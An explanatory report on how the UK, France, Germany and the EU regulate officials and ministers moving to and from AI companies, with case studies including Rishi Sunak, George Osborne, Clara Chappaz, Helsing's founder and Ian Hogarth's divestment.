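# The revolving door between European governments and AI companies

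## What the revolving door is and which rules apply

The revolving door is the movement of people between public bodies and the companies those bodies regulate, fund or buy from. The French call the move from a public post to a company *pantouflage*. European states had rules about the revolving door long before there was a sizeable AI industry. AI companies now recruit from the same pool as banks and defence firms. Ministers, advisers and officials in Britain, France, Germany and the EU institutions have gone to work for them, and founders, investors and researchers from the industry have taken public posts.

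The worry is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest could influence, or appear to influence, how someone does a public job. The phrase covers three different problems, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

A minister may go easy on a company, or steer money towards it, in the hope of a job there later. The damage happens while the minister is in office, perhaps years before anyone announces the job, and the company need not have offered or even discussed one. The motive is very hard to prove, because the decision will usually have had respectable reasons too. A cooling-off period is the time after leaving office during which a new job needs clearance or certain work is off limits. It helps only indirectly, by delaying the reward and making it less certain.

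A former official's contacts and inside knowledge become a problem on the day of departure. The official knows who is drafting the rule, what the department is willing to pay, and what a rival company told the government in confidence. A waiting period helps here because that knowledge becomes outdated. Conditions attached to the clearance of a job (in French, *réserves*), such as a ban on approaching former colleagues, also help.

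An adviser who owns shares in an AI company while advising on AI policy already has a conflict of interest, whatever job they take next, and a cooling-off period doesn't address it. The remedies are disclosure, recusal (staying out of a discussion or decision because of a private interest in it) and divestment (selling or giving up the holding).

The revolving door matters more in AI because a few companies build the most capable models, and governments are still writing and applying the rules for those models while signing large contracts with the companies. One official can end up regulating, funding and buying from the same company.

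Governments also benefit when people move between the state and AI companies. Few career officials have trained a large model or bought computing power at scale, and a government that cannot recruit people who have done so must largely take the companies' word for what their systems do. Baroness Gisela Stuart heads the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to Britain's civil service. Writing about the civil service in general, Stuart (2025), in *Advising on exits*, calls it vital that it can attract talented people and let them move in and out without damaging trust. Exit rules also affect recruitment, since anyone who expects to return to industry will want to know the terms of leaving before accepting a government job.

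Five questions apply to any particular move. What did the person decide in office that affected the company, or companies like it? Which rule, if any, applied? What conditions came with the clearance? Did anyone check that the person kept to them? Did the move, or the prospect of it, change a public decision? Knowing whether the person followed the rules doesn't answer the last question, because someone can keep to every condition after already having tilted a decision, or break one without affecting policy.

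### The United Kingdom

The UK's business appointment rules cover jobs taken after ministerial or Crown service. The government of the day sets these rules, which have no basis in statute. According to *Jobs after government*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, former ministers may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office and must seek advice before taking any outside job during that period.

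In each case, the adviser considers whether people might suspect the offer is a reward for decisions made in office, and whether the employer could misuse information the minister gained there. These correspond fairly closely to the risks that ministers favour a company in the hope of a job and that they later sell what they know. The adviser can recommend a delay, or conditions such as no commercial dealings with the old department, for up to two years after the minister leaves office. In exceptional circumstances he can recommend against taking the job at all.

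The rules for officials vary by rank. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, are supposed to wait three months before starting outside work. They and directors general, the next rank down, may not lobby the government for two years, and special advisers (ministers' political staff) face similar restrictions. Civil servants below those ranks need outside clearance only in certain circumstances, such as after making regulatory decisions that affected the new employer. Stuart notes that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves.

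Separate codes apply to non-executive chairs and board members of public bodies, such as Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired the research funder ARIA.

For years the senior cases went to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). Its members could gather facts, give advice and say publicly that someone had ignored it, but the matter then passed to ministers in the Cabinet Office. Lord Pickles, a former chair, called the committee "toothless". By June 2025 his criticism was harsher, and Markson (2025), in *Revolving-doors shakeup*, quotes him telling MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless".

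The UK government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025. According to the official notice, *ACOBA's closure* (2025), former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, while officials at director general level and above, along with the most senior special advisers, apply through their departments to the Civil Service Commission. Alex Burghart, the Conservative who shadowed the Cabinet Office, doubted the Commission's role in this arrangement. He pointed out that the Commission exists to ensure civil servants are appointed on merit, while ministers appoint special advisers without competition.

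The reform changed who applies the rules much more than it changed their powers. The Institute for Government observes that the Labour government left the appointment rules themselves alone. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, mainly wanted faster decisions. Markson reports his complaint that applicants waited weeks or months for a decision, which put people off government roles. He asked for a quick route for low-risk work such as journalism and academia, leaving more time for difficult cases. He also wanted the Commission to consider late applications. ACOBA normally refused to look at a job that someone had already started, so a person who broke the rules could carry on with no conditions.

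The Commission has promised some additional scrutiny. It publishes its advice once the new job is public, and Stuart planned audits, starting in 2026, to check whether departments apply the rules properly to their more junior leavers. The audits would not check what former officials do in their new jobs.

The one new financial consequence is weak. McFadden said the government would ask ministers who seriously breach the appointment rules to repay their severance, which is worth three months' salary. The Institute for Government points out that no one can compel a former minister to repay it without new legislation. Even with such a law, losing three months of a ministerial salary would do little to deter someone from joining a large technology company.

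In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the standards watchdog that succeeded the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called for stronger rules on post-government jobs and wider transparency about who is trying to influence ministers and senior officials (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). Its recommendation on sanctions was fairly cautious, since exploring them does not guarantee their introduction. Nine months after ACOBA's closure, the gap that Pickles complained about was still open.

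### France

France has gone further in law. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which parliament created in 2013, rules on the private jobs of former ministers and of many officials. About 15,000 people must have such moves checked by the HATVP, according to *Douze ans au service de l’intégrité publique* (Maïa, 2026), a review of its first twelve years that its president, Jean Maïa, published in May 2026. The 15,000 include members of the government, ministers' advisers, the president's staff, the main local executives, members of independent regulators and the most senior officials.

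All other public employees go to their own employer first. An employer in serious doubt consults an in-house ethics adviser, and turns to the HATVP if the doubt persists. The HATVP gave only 27 opinions by this route in 2025. Maïa suspects that some of those employers had no real doubt and wanted another body to refuse the move. In 2024, this route accounted for 44% of the HATVP's refusals of moves into the private sector.

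When a case does reach the HATVP, its members first consider the criminal law. Article 432-13 of the penal code makes it an offence for former ministers and officials to work for, advise or invest in a company if, while in office, they supervised it, signed or advised on contracts with it, or proposed or advised on decisions about its operations. The ban lasts for three years after those duties end. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €200,000 fine, which a court can raise to double the proceeds of the offence.

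The offence depends on whether the official dealt with a specific company. It may well not cover a minister who shaped policy for a whole sector without handling any one company's affairs, or one who joins a company that did not exist at the time. Maïa finds parts of the definition unclear enough to cause real misunderstanding and wants Parliament to review it. He wants to focus on the cases that are truly a problem, so a revision could narrow the offence as easily as widen it.

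A lawful job can still pose ethical risks if it casts doubt on the independence or neutrality of the person's former service, or gives the employer unfair access. Most conditions stem from these risks. The HATVP reviews the person's last three years in public functions, and its oversight of former ministers lasts for three years after they leave office.

A law of 25 July 2024 added foreign influence to the risks the HATVP examines. For certain officeholders, the HATVP now checks whether a new job could give a foreign power influence over French decisions. The window for this risk is five years. The HATVP's *Rapport d'activité 2025* treats this check as part of its ordinary examination of moves. A job at an American AI laboratory is not work for a foreign state merely because the company is foreign.

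The HATVP must also give its opinion before someone from the private sector is appointed to advise a minister or to take one of the highest administrative posts. For most other recruits from the private sector, the employer makes its own assessment.

The authority rarely blocks a move. In February 2026, Maïa told the National Assembly's law committee that it bars fewer than 10% of moves and clears about 75% with conditions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). The annual figures are similar. In 2024 the authority issued 639 opinions, of which 95.5% found the job compatible and 74.3% carried conditions (HATVP, *Veille juridique mai juin 2025*, 2025). In 2025 it issued 641, of which 76.7% carried conditions (HATVP, *Veille juridique mai juin 2026*, 2026).

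These numbers may reflect leniency, or people with hopeless cases may never apply. Either way, the French system relies mainly on conditions, so its effectiveness depends on how well they are enforced.

On paper the conditions are strong. In a July 2025 ruling cited by Maïa, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the HATVP's refusals and conditional clearances bind both the official and the employing administration. The employer has no discretion when carrying out such an opinion, and the official can challenge the opinion itself in court. The court's litigation assembly, its highest judicial panel, also heard two appeals against three other HATVP decisions, both described in the Conseil d'État's *Prévention des conflits d’intérêts*. It ruled for the first time on the checking of a minister's declaration of interests and clarified how the HATVP should examine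 officials' moves to companies. By contrast, people could legally ignore ACOBA's advice.

The system's weak point is checking whether people comply with the conditions. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, examined the system in May 2025. Its report, *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), describes conditions as very frequent, their monitoring as haphazard and sanctions as very rare. Maïa does not really dispute this. At the February hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe alluded to the case of Cédric O, the former digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, without naming him. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether his authority could enforce its conditions at all. He mentioned a new inspection plan and a small unit that searches public sources for signs of breaches.

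If the HATVP finds one, it can publish a special report and send the file to the prosecutor. Officials also risk disciplinary action, a pension cut and a bar on being rehired. Maïa cites OECD scores on which France meets all the criteria for the quality of its conflict-of-interest rules and 78% of those for putting them into practice, against averages of 80% and 45%. Other countries also have a gap between their rules and their practice, and France's is smaller than most.

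A reform is under way, though it may not fix this weakness. Maïa's review contains 43 proposals, including a wider right to demand documents, which would help in checking whether conditions are followed. He also proposes replacing the criminal penalty with swift administrative ones, but only for people who fail to file a declaration. A former minister who declared a job, received a clearance with conditions and then ignored them would face no new penalty.

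In September 2026 the minister for relations with Parliament, Laurent Panifous, announced a bill that would take up several of the proposals. LCP's *Le projet de loi renforçant les prérogatives de la Haute Autorité* (2026) describes plans to let the authority impose sanctions and to rename it the High Authority for Public Integrity. The government presented the bill on 10 November with a companion organic bill, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 10 novembre 2026* (2026). Boursorama's *Le gouvernement veut réformer la Haute Autorité pour la transparence* (2026) reports that the package also lightens some existing duties.

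The bill went to the Senate first, according to the official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions relatives à l'intégrité publique*. La Lettre's *HATVP : Jean Maïa cuisiné en tout petit comité au Sénat* (2026) reported on 7 December that the bill had lost several provisions Jean Maïa cared about before reaching the Senate, and that he had discussed the financial penalties with the Senate's rapporteur, Catherine Di Folco. The Senate had not yet put the bill on its agenda, and little time remains before the presidential election due in 2027.

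### Germany

German law has included a waiting period for former ministers since 2015. Under sections 6a to 6d of the Federal Ministers Act, a minister who plans to take a job outside the public service within 18 months of leaving office must notify the federal government in writing. This duty begins when the minister starts preparing for the job or someone offers the prospect of one. The same rules apply to parliamentary state secretaries, who are junior ministers.

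The cabinet can then forbid the job wholly or in part if it fears harm to the public interest. The Act gives two main grounds: the new work falls in an area the minister dealt with in office, or it could damage public trust in the government's integrity. A ban should not normally exceed a year, but in serious cases it can last the full 18 months, and the former minister receives a transitional allowance during the ban. A three-member panel first makes a recommendation, which the government must publish with its decision, so the public can see when the cabinet overrules the panel. But the cabinet still makes the decision, and its members may be judging a party colleague. The Act also sets no fine for a minister who fails to give notice of a new job.

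Career officials come under section 105 of the Federal Civil Service Act, which is stricter. Retired civil servants, and former ones with pension rights, must report any outside work that is connected with their duties in their last five years of service and could harm official interests. The duty to report lasts five years after leaving, or three for those who retire at the standard age. Their former ministry must forbid the work if it expects such harm. A retired official who ignores the ban commits a disciplinary offence and can lose part of their pension. A section head who joins an AI company can therefore be subject to controls for more than three times as long as the minister they served, and face a heavier penalty for breaking them. Section 105 does not cover staff on ordinary employment contracts, who can include specialists hired from industry.

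### The European Union

Members of the European Commission follow a 2018 code of conduct. For two years after leaving office, or three for a former president, they must give the Commission at least two months' notice of a new professional activity. If the activity relates to their former portfolio, the Commission consults an Independent Ethical Committee before deciding on it. During the same period, former commissioners may not lobby the Commission's members or staff on behalf of a business, client or employer about matters they were responsible for.

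The Commission can publicly reprimand a former member. For serious breaches, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to take away a former commissioner's pension rights under article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. As in Germany, an institution makes the first decision about one of its own former members.

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations covers EU officials, including staff of the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. For two years after leaving, an official must declare any new occupation. The institution may forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to the official's work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate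 interests. If the institution doesn't respond within 30 working days, it is deemed to have agreed. For the first 12 months, senior officials are also banned, in principle, from lobbying former colleagues about matters they handled.

### The rules side by side

| Who is covered | For how long | Who decides | What sanction exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministers | 2 years | Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who can only advise | None in law; a request to repay severance |
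| UK senior officials and special advisers | 2 years | Civil Service Commission advises on the most senior; departments handle the rest | No statutory penalty |
| French ministers | 3 years; 5 for foreign influence | HATVP, with binding effect | Special report and referral to the prosecutor; up to 3 years in prison and a €200,000 fine under article 432-13 |
| French officials | 3 years | HATVP for the most senior; the employer for others | The same criminal penalty; disciplinary action, pension cut, bar on rehiring |
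| German federal ministers | Notice for 18 months; bans normally up to 12, at most 18 | Federal government, after a three-member panel's recommendation | No fine in the Act |
| German federal civil servants | 5 years; 3 after retirement at the standard age | The official's last ministry | Disciplinary action, including pension cuts |
| EU commissioners | 2 years; 3 for the president | Commission, after its ethical committee's opinion where the job relates to the portfolio | Public reprimand; loss of pension rights through the Court of Justice |
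| EU officials | 2 years; 12-month lobbying ban for senior staff | The official's former institution | Disciplinary action, including pension cuts |

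## Leaving government for an AI company

The time between leaving office and starting a new job determines whether anyone reviews the move. Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister until 2015, began work at Facebook on 22 October 2018, according to Reuters' *Facebook hires ex UK deputy prime minister Nick Clegg* (2018). Neelie Kroes, the EU's digital commissioner until the end of October 2014, joined the board of the software company Salesforce on 1 May 2016, as Salesforce (2016) had announced that March. On 4 May, the ride-hailing company Uber unveiled a policy advisory board with Kroes as chair. *Uber's New Policy Advisory Board Taps Business and Political Heavyweights* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that the board had met earlier that week.

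UK Parliament (2025) lists 9 October 2025 as the day former prime minister Rishi Sunak started at Microsoft, and its entry for his Anthropic job gives the same date. George Osborne, a former chancellor (finance minister), was due to start at OpenAI in January 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* (2025). Matt Clifford began at Anthropic on 1 September 2026, according to a report quoted by Penfrat (2026). He had agreed to keep chairing ARIA until 6 November, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026).

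| Person and public post | Left office | New job | Start | Gap in months | Waiting period in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg, UK deputy prime minister | 8 May 2015 | Facebook | 22 October 2018 | 41 | 2 years |
| Neelie Kroes, EU commissioner | 31 October 2014 | Salesforce board | 1 May 2016 | 18 | 18 months |
| Neelie Kroes, EU commissioner | 31 October 2014 | Uber advisory board | 4 May 2016 (announced) | 18 | 18 months |
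| Rishi Sunak, UK prime minister | 5 July 2024 | Microsoft and Anthropic | 9 October 2025 | 15 | 2 years |
| George Osborne, UK chancellor | 13 July 2016 | OpenAI | January 2026 | About 114 | 2 years |
| Cédric O, French digital minister | May 2022 | Mistral | April 2023, when the company was founded | About 11 | 3 years |
| Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA | 6 November 2026 (agreed date) | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | None; an overlap of two months | Separate code for public bodies |

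Sunak and O took their jobs before their waiting periods had ended. Clifford took his before leaving his public post, which a waiting period can't prevent. Kroes's 18-month waiting period ended on 30 April 2016, and she joined the Salesforce board the next day. The Commission later extended the period to two years, which would have delayed her by six months.

Clegg and Osborne were long past the two-year limit, so neither had to seek advice. A former minister's contacts can still be useful after that. What Osborne knew about the Treasury's plans in 2016 is of very little use to OpenAI now, but he still knows the people who worked there, some of whom have since been promoted. However, a rule that covered his move would have to last almost ten years, and few people would become ministers on those terms, least of all those with a career to go back to.

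### Rishi Sunak at Microsoft and Anthropic

Sunak's case is the best documented, because ACOBA published its reasoning for each job. Both jobs are paid, part-time senior adviser roles. He told the committee that he would give the companies' leaders his view of economic and geopolitical trends, and that he would not advise on UK policy or have contact with the UK government.

Rishi Sunak had little contact with Anthropic while in office. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his job with the company, he met it once, at a roundtable in May 2023 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically. The government's agreements with the company began with a memorandum of understanding in February 2025, after he had left office. Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition.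 ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, though it noted that he had introduced policies that might have helped a company like Anthropic. He was the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and set up what is now AISI.

Sunak had a closer relationship with Microsoft. In November 2023 he announced the company's £2.5 billion investment in Britain, and ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job also lists roundtables with the company and a one-to-one conversation with its co-founder Bill Gates. He had separate meetings with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. His government passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which gave the competition regulator powers it could use against Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft is also one of the state's largest suppliers, under an agreement worth about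 £9 billion over five years that was made in October 2024, after he left office. ACOBA again found no decision that he could reasonably be thought to have taken with the job in mind.

These findings look right on specific favours, but they depend heavily on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told the committee. The meetings listed for the Microsoft application include one with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023 that is missing from the Anthropic letter. It could well be the May roundtable listed under the wrong month, but nobody seems to have compared the two lists.

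ACOBA worried more about information and access. His knowledge had become less valuable after fourteen months and a change of government, but the committee thought it would be hard to show that all of it was out of date. It also judged that if he initiated any contact with the government for either company, the suspicion of lobbying would be impossible to remove.

The conditions for the two jobs are almost identical. Sunak may never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years from leaving office, he also could not:

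- lobby the UK government for the companies, or use his contacts to win them influence or business;
- advise them on bids for, or contracts with, the UK government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister;
- initiate any engagement with the government on their behalf.

The last condition left ministers free to contact Sunak. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) for his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had stated a few months earlier that contact initiated by the government would not break the rules. Booth-Smith answered a job advertisement and joined Anthropic's external affairs team about eleven months after leaving Downing Street. He had observed the May 2023 meeting. ACOBA also barred him from lobbying contacts he had made in other governments to win business for Anthropic, a restriction it did not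 spell out for Sunak.

Both companies promised in writing to keep Sunak's work separate from lobbying. Outside scrutiny was more limited, as ACOBA closed four days after he started and the two-year conditions expired on 5 July 2026, less than nine months into either job. He is still banned from using privileged information and, as long as he is an MP, from paid lobbying under Commons rules.

Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay from both jobs to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. That weakens the charge that he was profiting from his office. It does not affect the risks ACOBA took most seriously, which concerned information and access, because the companies get the same adviser either way.

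Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objects to such moves. According to The Next Web's summary of his argument, someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government may make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. ACOBA's limits on subject matter were meant to address roughly this problem. But companies get advice on "strategy" in private, and outsiders can't tell when it becomes advice on how British ministers think. Sunak responded that the companies wanted his 14 years of experience in financial services before politics and his Stanford MBA. He was 44 when he left Downing Street, and it would be odd to expect him never to work in the field he knew best.

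### George Osborne and Nick Clegg

OpenAI hired Osborne to lead its work with governments on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). This programme, OpenAI for Countries, is the overseas arm of Stargate, the company's $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States.

In January 2026 he and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, were pitching the programme to government officials, according to RTÉ. His article for the company, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), is both a policy argument and a sales pitch. It warns that countries which make little use of advanced AI risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse. In November the programme produced a memorandum of understanding with Chile, under which OpenAI will help train civil servants and support the use of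 AI in public administration.

Osborne's old contacts matter most visibly in Canada. In September 2026 he attended an investment summit in Toronto hosted by the prime minister, Mark Carney, whom he had recruited in 2012 to run the Bank of England. *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was looking for data centre partners there and that Osborne called Carney's long-term plan "very impressive". Had he taken the job within two years of leaving the Treasury, a condition like Booth-Smith's might have kept him away from Carney, but by 2026 he was free to deal with him.

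Britain has had less from OpenAI. In April 2026 the company paused Stargate UK, a project in north-east England that was to start with 8,000 Nvidia chips and grow to 31,000. It said it would go ahead when energy costs and regulation allowed. These terms put some pressure on British ministers, and Osborne, as a former chancellor, would know how they are likely to respond. But there is no public evidence that he was involved in the pause, or that he has changed any British decision since he joined the company.

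Clegg's job changed after he joined Facebook. *Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook's New Head of Global Affairs?* (Bach, 2018) describes his first post, as vice president of global affairs and communications. He later became president of global affairs at Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company, and stayed until 2025. In 2018 Facebook needed someone who could talk to governments about privacy, elections and harmful content. By the time he left, Meta was also one of the main developers of general-purpose AI models, and he had become one of its chief advocates on AI rules. Even with a four-year waiting period, the review would have considered a job at a social network rather than at an AI developer. ACOBA told applicants to report any change in their role, but only while the rules still applied to them.

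In May 2025, while Parliament was debating copyright, he said that forcing companies to get artists' permission before training models on their work would kill Britain's AI industry. He has also joined the board of Nscale, a British data centre company that was OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK and that signed a $45 billion computing deal with Anthropic in August 2026.

There is a reasonable defence of hiring people like Clegg and Osborne. A company whose engineers have never dealt with a parliament will misread what governments want, and officials benefit from talking to someone who understands their constraints. That defence is weaker when the person's job is to persuade governments to sign deals than when it is to explain government to the company.

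### Two French opinions

The HATVP's published opinions show how it fits conditions to the person. Two former ministers who went into AI work got noticeably different terms.

Stanislas Guerini was minister for the civil service and state reform, with a short break, from May 2022 to September 2024. He asked to become a managing partner at Artefact, a consultancy specialising in AI and data. HATVP cleared him in its *Délibération n° 2026-151 du 2 juin 2026* (2026), about 20 months after he left government. It dismissed the criminal risk based on his own statement that he had taken no relevant decision about Artefact or its group, but left the final decision to the criminal courts.

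Guerini may not approach the departments he used to direct until 21 September 2027. He must also stay away from former ministerial colleagues who are still in government, and from his former advisers while they hold public posts, for three years after he last worked with each of them. These limits apply only to Guerini, so Artefact's other partners can approach the same departments at any time.

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI and digital affairs until 5 October 2025, applied a month later to open a one-person consultancy. Her case was harder than Guerini's because the HATVP knew which company he was joining but could not know who her clients would be. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) warned that she could commit the offence in article 432-13 just by accepting certain clients.

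It therefore forbade her to work for or invest in any company about which she had taken a relevant decision in the previous three years. She may not approach her former departments, and she may not work for them, paid or unpaid, directly or indirectly, until dates in December 2027 and October 2028. The opinion on Guerini doesn't ban him from working for his old departments, which is odd because he was joining a consultancy.

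The HATVP also invited Chappaz to consult it, for three years, before taking on any AI or digital client or a stake in such a company. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the opinion for a former AI minister, but she can ignore it because the authority left it out of the list of binding conditions. She would still risk prosecution if she chose a client whose affairs she had handled, but a company that had only benefited from her general policy could hire her without any further check.

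Six days before the opinion, the government had appointed Chappaz ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The HATVP noted that it was examining only her past ministerial duties. Her superiors were responsible for deciding whether she could advise companies while representing the state.

### Gundbert Scherf and Helsing

The best-known German example is Gundbert Scherf, an official who had been a McKinsey consultant before he joined the defence ministry in 2014. Katrin Suder, also from McKinsey, was then the state secretary in charge of procurement, and Scherf helped manage the ministry's large arms projects. He returned to McKinsey as a partner in 2016. In 2021 he, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing, which develops AI for weapons and military aircraft.

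The rules for former ministers never applied to him. Section 105 of the Federal Civil Service Act would not have applied either if he was on an ordinary employment contract, as outside specialists often are. Even if it had, its five-year period would have ended in 2021, the year Helsing began.

His return to McKinsey deserved more scrutiny than the founding of Helsing. He went back with little or no gap after leaving the ministry, and a consultant who has just seen a ministry's plans from the inside is valuable to a firm that sells advice to ministries. In 2019 and 2020, before Helsing existed, a Bundestag committee of inquiry examined the defence ministry's consultancy contracts.

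Helsing's government contracts came later. In 2023 Germany chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to equip the electronic-warfare version of the Eurofighter jet. Germany then paid for Helsing drones for Ukraine. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved a first order of attack drones for the German army from Helsing and a rival, Stark. The order was worth about €540 million, split almost equally between the two companies, with options for much more.

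No public evidence connects these contracts to decisions that Scherf made in the ministry. He left nearly ten years before the drone order. By then, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had transformed demand, and parliament has to approve any defence purchase above €25 million. His time in the ministry probably taught him how it buys, which is an advantage over founders who don't know the process. That knowledge can also serve the public, because German defence procurement has long favoured a few established manufacturers, and a new company without it may never manage to bid.

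### Brussels after Neelie Kroes

Kroes's contacts with Uber began well before the job start dates in the table. In September 2014, while she was still a commissioner, an Uber employee wrote that the company was getting her to join its advisory board, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Kroes-ing through the revolving door*. When the campaign group asked the Commission in 2016 for its paperwork on the move, the Commission replied that there had been no application and that the role fell outside the notification period.

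Former Commissioner Neelie Kroes had written to the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to ask for an exemption that would let her work for Uber early. Brussels Signal's *EC ‘sought to cover up request by former Commissioner Neelie Kroes’* (2023) relays an investigation by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money, which found that the Commission pressed her to withdraw the request rather than refusing it, which would have left a public record.

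The Uber Files, a leak of internal company documents that journalists published in 2022, contained further allegations about Kroes. Euronews (2022) reported that during her waiting period she tried to get the Dutch government to make the police "back off" from an investigation into Uber's Amsterdam office. ICIJ's *Macron, Kroes under pressure as Uber Files puts spotlight on high-power lobbying* reports that Uber offered her $200,000 to chair the board and that its executives discussed the risk that she would become a "poster child" for the revolving door. Kroes denied having had any formal or informal role at Uber before the waiting period ended. The EU's anti-fraud office investigated and closed the case in 2023 without confirming any wrongdoing. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, pointed to a gap in the rules on former commissioners, which did not cover lobbying of national politicians.

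O'Reilly opened an inquiry into the withdrawn requests in 2024. The European Commission defended them, arguing that former commissioners have a right to work under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and that once someone drops a plan, there is no longer a real job for the public to know about. She disagreed. The European Ombudsman's *Ethics committee opinions on commissioners’ intended new jobs should be made public* (2024) records her suggestion that the Commission publish every future opinion of its ethics committee, including negative ones that lead a former commissioner to withdraw. This seems the better position, because the negative opinions would show other commissioners, and the companies that want to hire them, which jobs the committee opposes.

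Commission officials also move to technology companies. Aura Salla, an adviser at the Commission, became Facebook's head of EU affairs in 2020, and Finnish voters elected her to the European Parliament in 2024. The Ombudsman's latest inquiry into staff moves concerned senior competition officials who joined law firms. European Ombudsman's *What's new* (2024) lists the inquiry as closed in September 2024. Such firms may advise companies on mergers and investigations that the officials' former colleagues handle, though joining one is less direct than working for a technology company.

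O'Reilly asked the Commission to publish without delay the limits it had set on one such official, who had gone to an American corporate law firm. The Commission answered that it had to follow the Staff Regulations, which provide for an annual report on cases involving lobbying. By the time such a report appears, much of a 12-month lobbying ban may have passed, and rivals who might have noticed a breach won't have known what the limits were.

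An earlier inquiry found "systemic" maladministration in the Commission's handling of staff moves. The European Ombudsman has since maintained that the Commission would be prudent to forbid a job temporarily when it cannot monitor or enforce restrictions on it. A temporary ban could be harsh for junior staff, who have to earn a living. It would be easier on commissioners, since one who serves a full five-year term can draw 55% of basic salary for two years after leaving, which is as long as the notification period lasts.

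## Coming from the AI industry into a public post

When Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, almost nobody in Whitehall had worked on advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the taskforce's chair, later wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Most of the people qualified to do this work were employed by AI companies or owned stakes in them.

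The taskforce became AISI and recruited from the AI labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser. By late 2024 AISI was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies gave it that access voluntarily, so it helped to have staff whom their engineers took seriously. Career officials probably could not have built the same thing in eighteen months.

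### Declaration, divestment, recusal and suspension

Hogarth held shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI when he joined, and all four companies' work fell directly within the taskforce's remit. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms he agreed with the department's permanent secretary.

Hogarth first had to declare what he owned. A declaration doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but officials can't deal with one they don't know about. Outsiders can check how well officials have dealt with it only once the declaration is public. The publication log for DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) begins only on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started.

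Divestment is the strongest safeguard because it ends the financial interest. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT considered out of scope. The agreement fixed the price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he gained nothing from any later rise in their value. Anthropic is now worth many times what it was then, so the rule probably cost him a lot of money. But shares in private start-ups can be hard to sell. Hogarth kept a holding in Stability AI, under arrangements meant to prevent him from gaining personally. Divestment also doesn't address conflicts that arise from friendships or the hope of a later job.

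Recusal is easier to arrange than divestment, since nobody has to sell anything. Hogarth agreed to keep out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. Recusal works well for a contract with one named supplier but badly for general policy on computing power or copyright, which affects hundreds of companies at once, and an adviser on AI can't withdraw from every discussion of AI.

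The remaining tool is to suspend an outside role, so that the person doesn't serve two employers at once. But both sides know that the person can still go back to the job. Hogarth kept his main outside role, as a general partner at the venture capital firm Plural, and recused himself from its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. DSIT's record, last updated in February 2025, shows his term as chair running to 9 December 2025.

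### Why unpaid advisers face lighter rules

The UK government asks ministers to formally attest to their interests when they take office and every year afterwards, according to its *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026). The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards decides which interests to publish after hearing from the minister and the department.

Hogarth held a different kind of post, a direct ministerial appointment. A minister picks the person, usually for less than 18 months and without an open competition. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), such advisers are public office holders and normally work unpaid. They are not civil servants and cannot exercise executive authority, although their advice may inform decisions. They must declare their interests to their department, which decides what to publish.

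There are sensible reasons to be lenient with unpaid advisers. Someone who gives the government a few months' unpaid work can't reasonably be expected to sell a business or give up a salary. Strict terms would leave ministers choosing mainly among retired people and the very rich. But an unpaid adviser may well have more influence than a junior minister, even though the rules treat the post as minor because it is short and carries no formal power.

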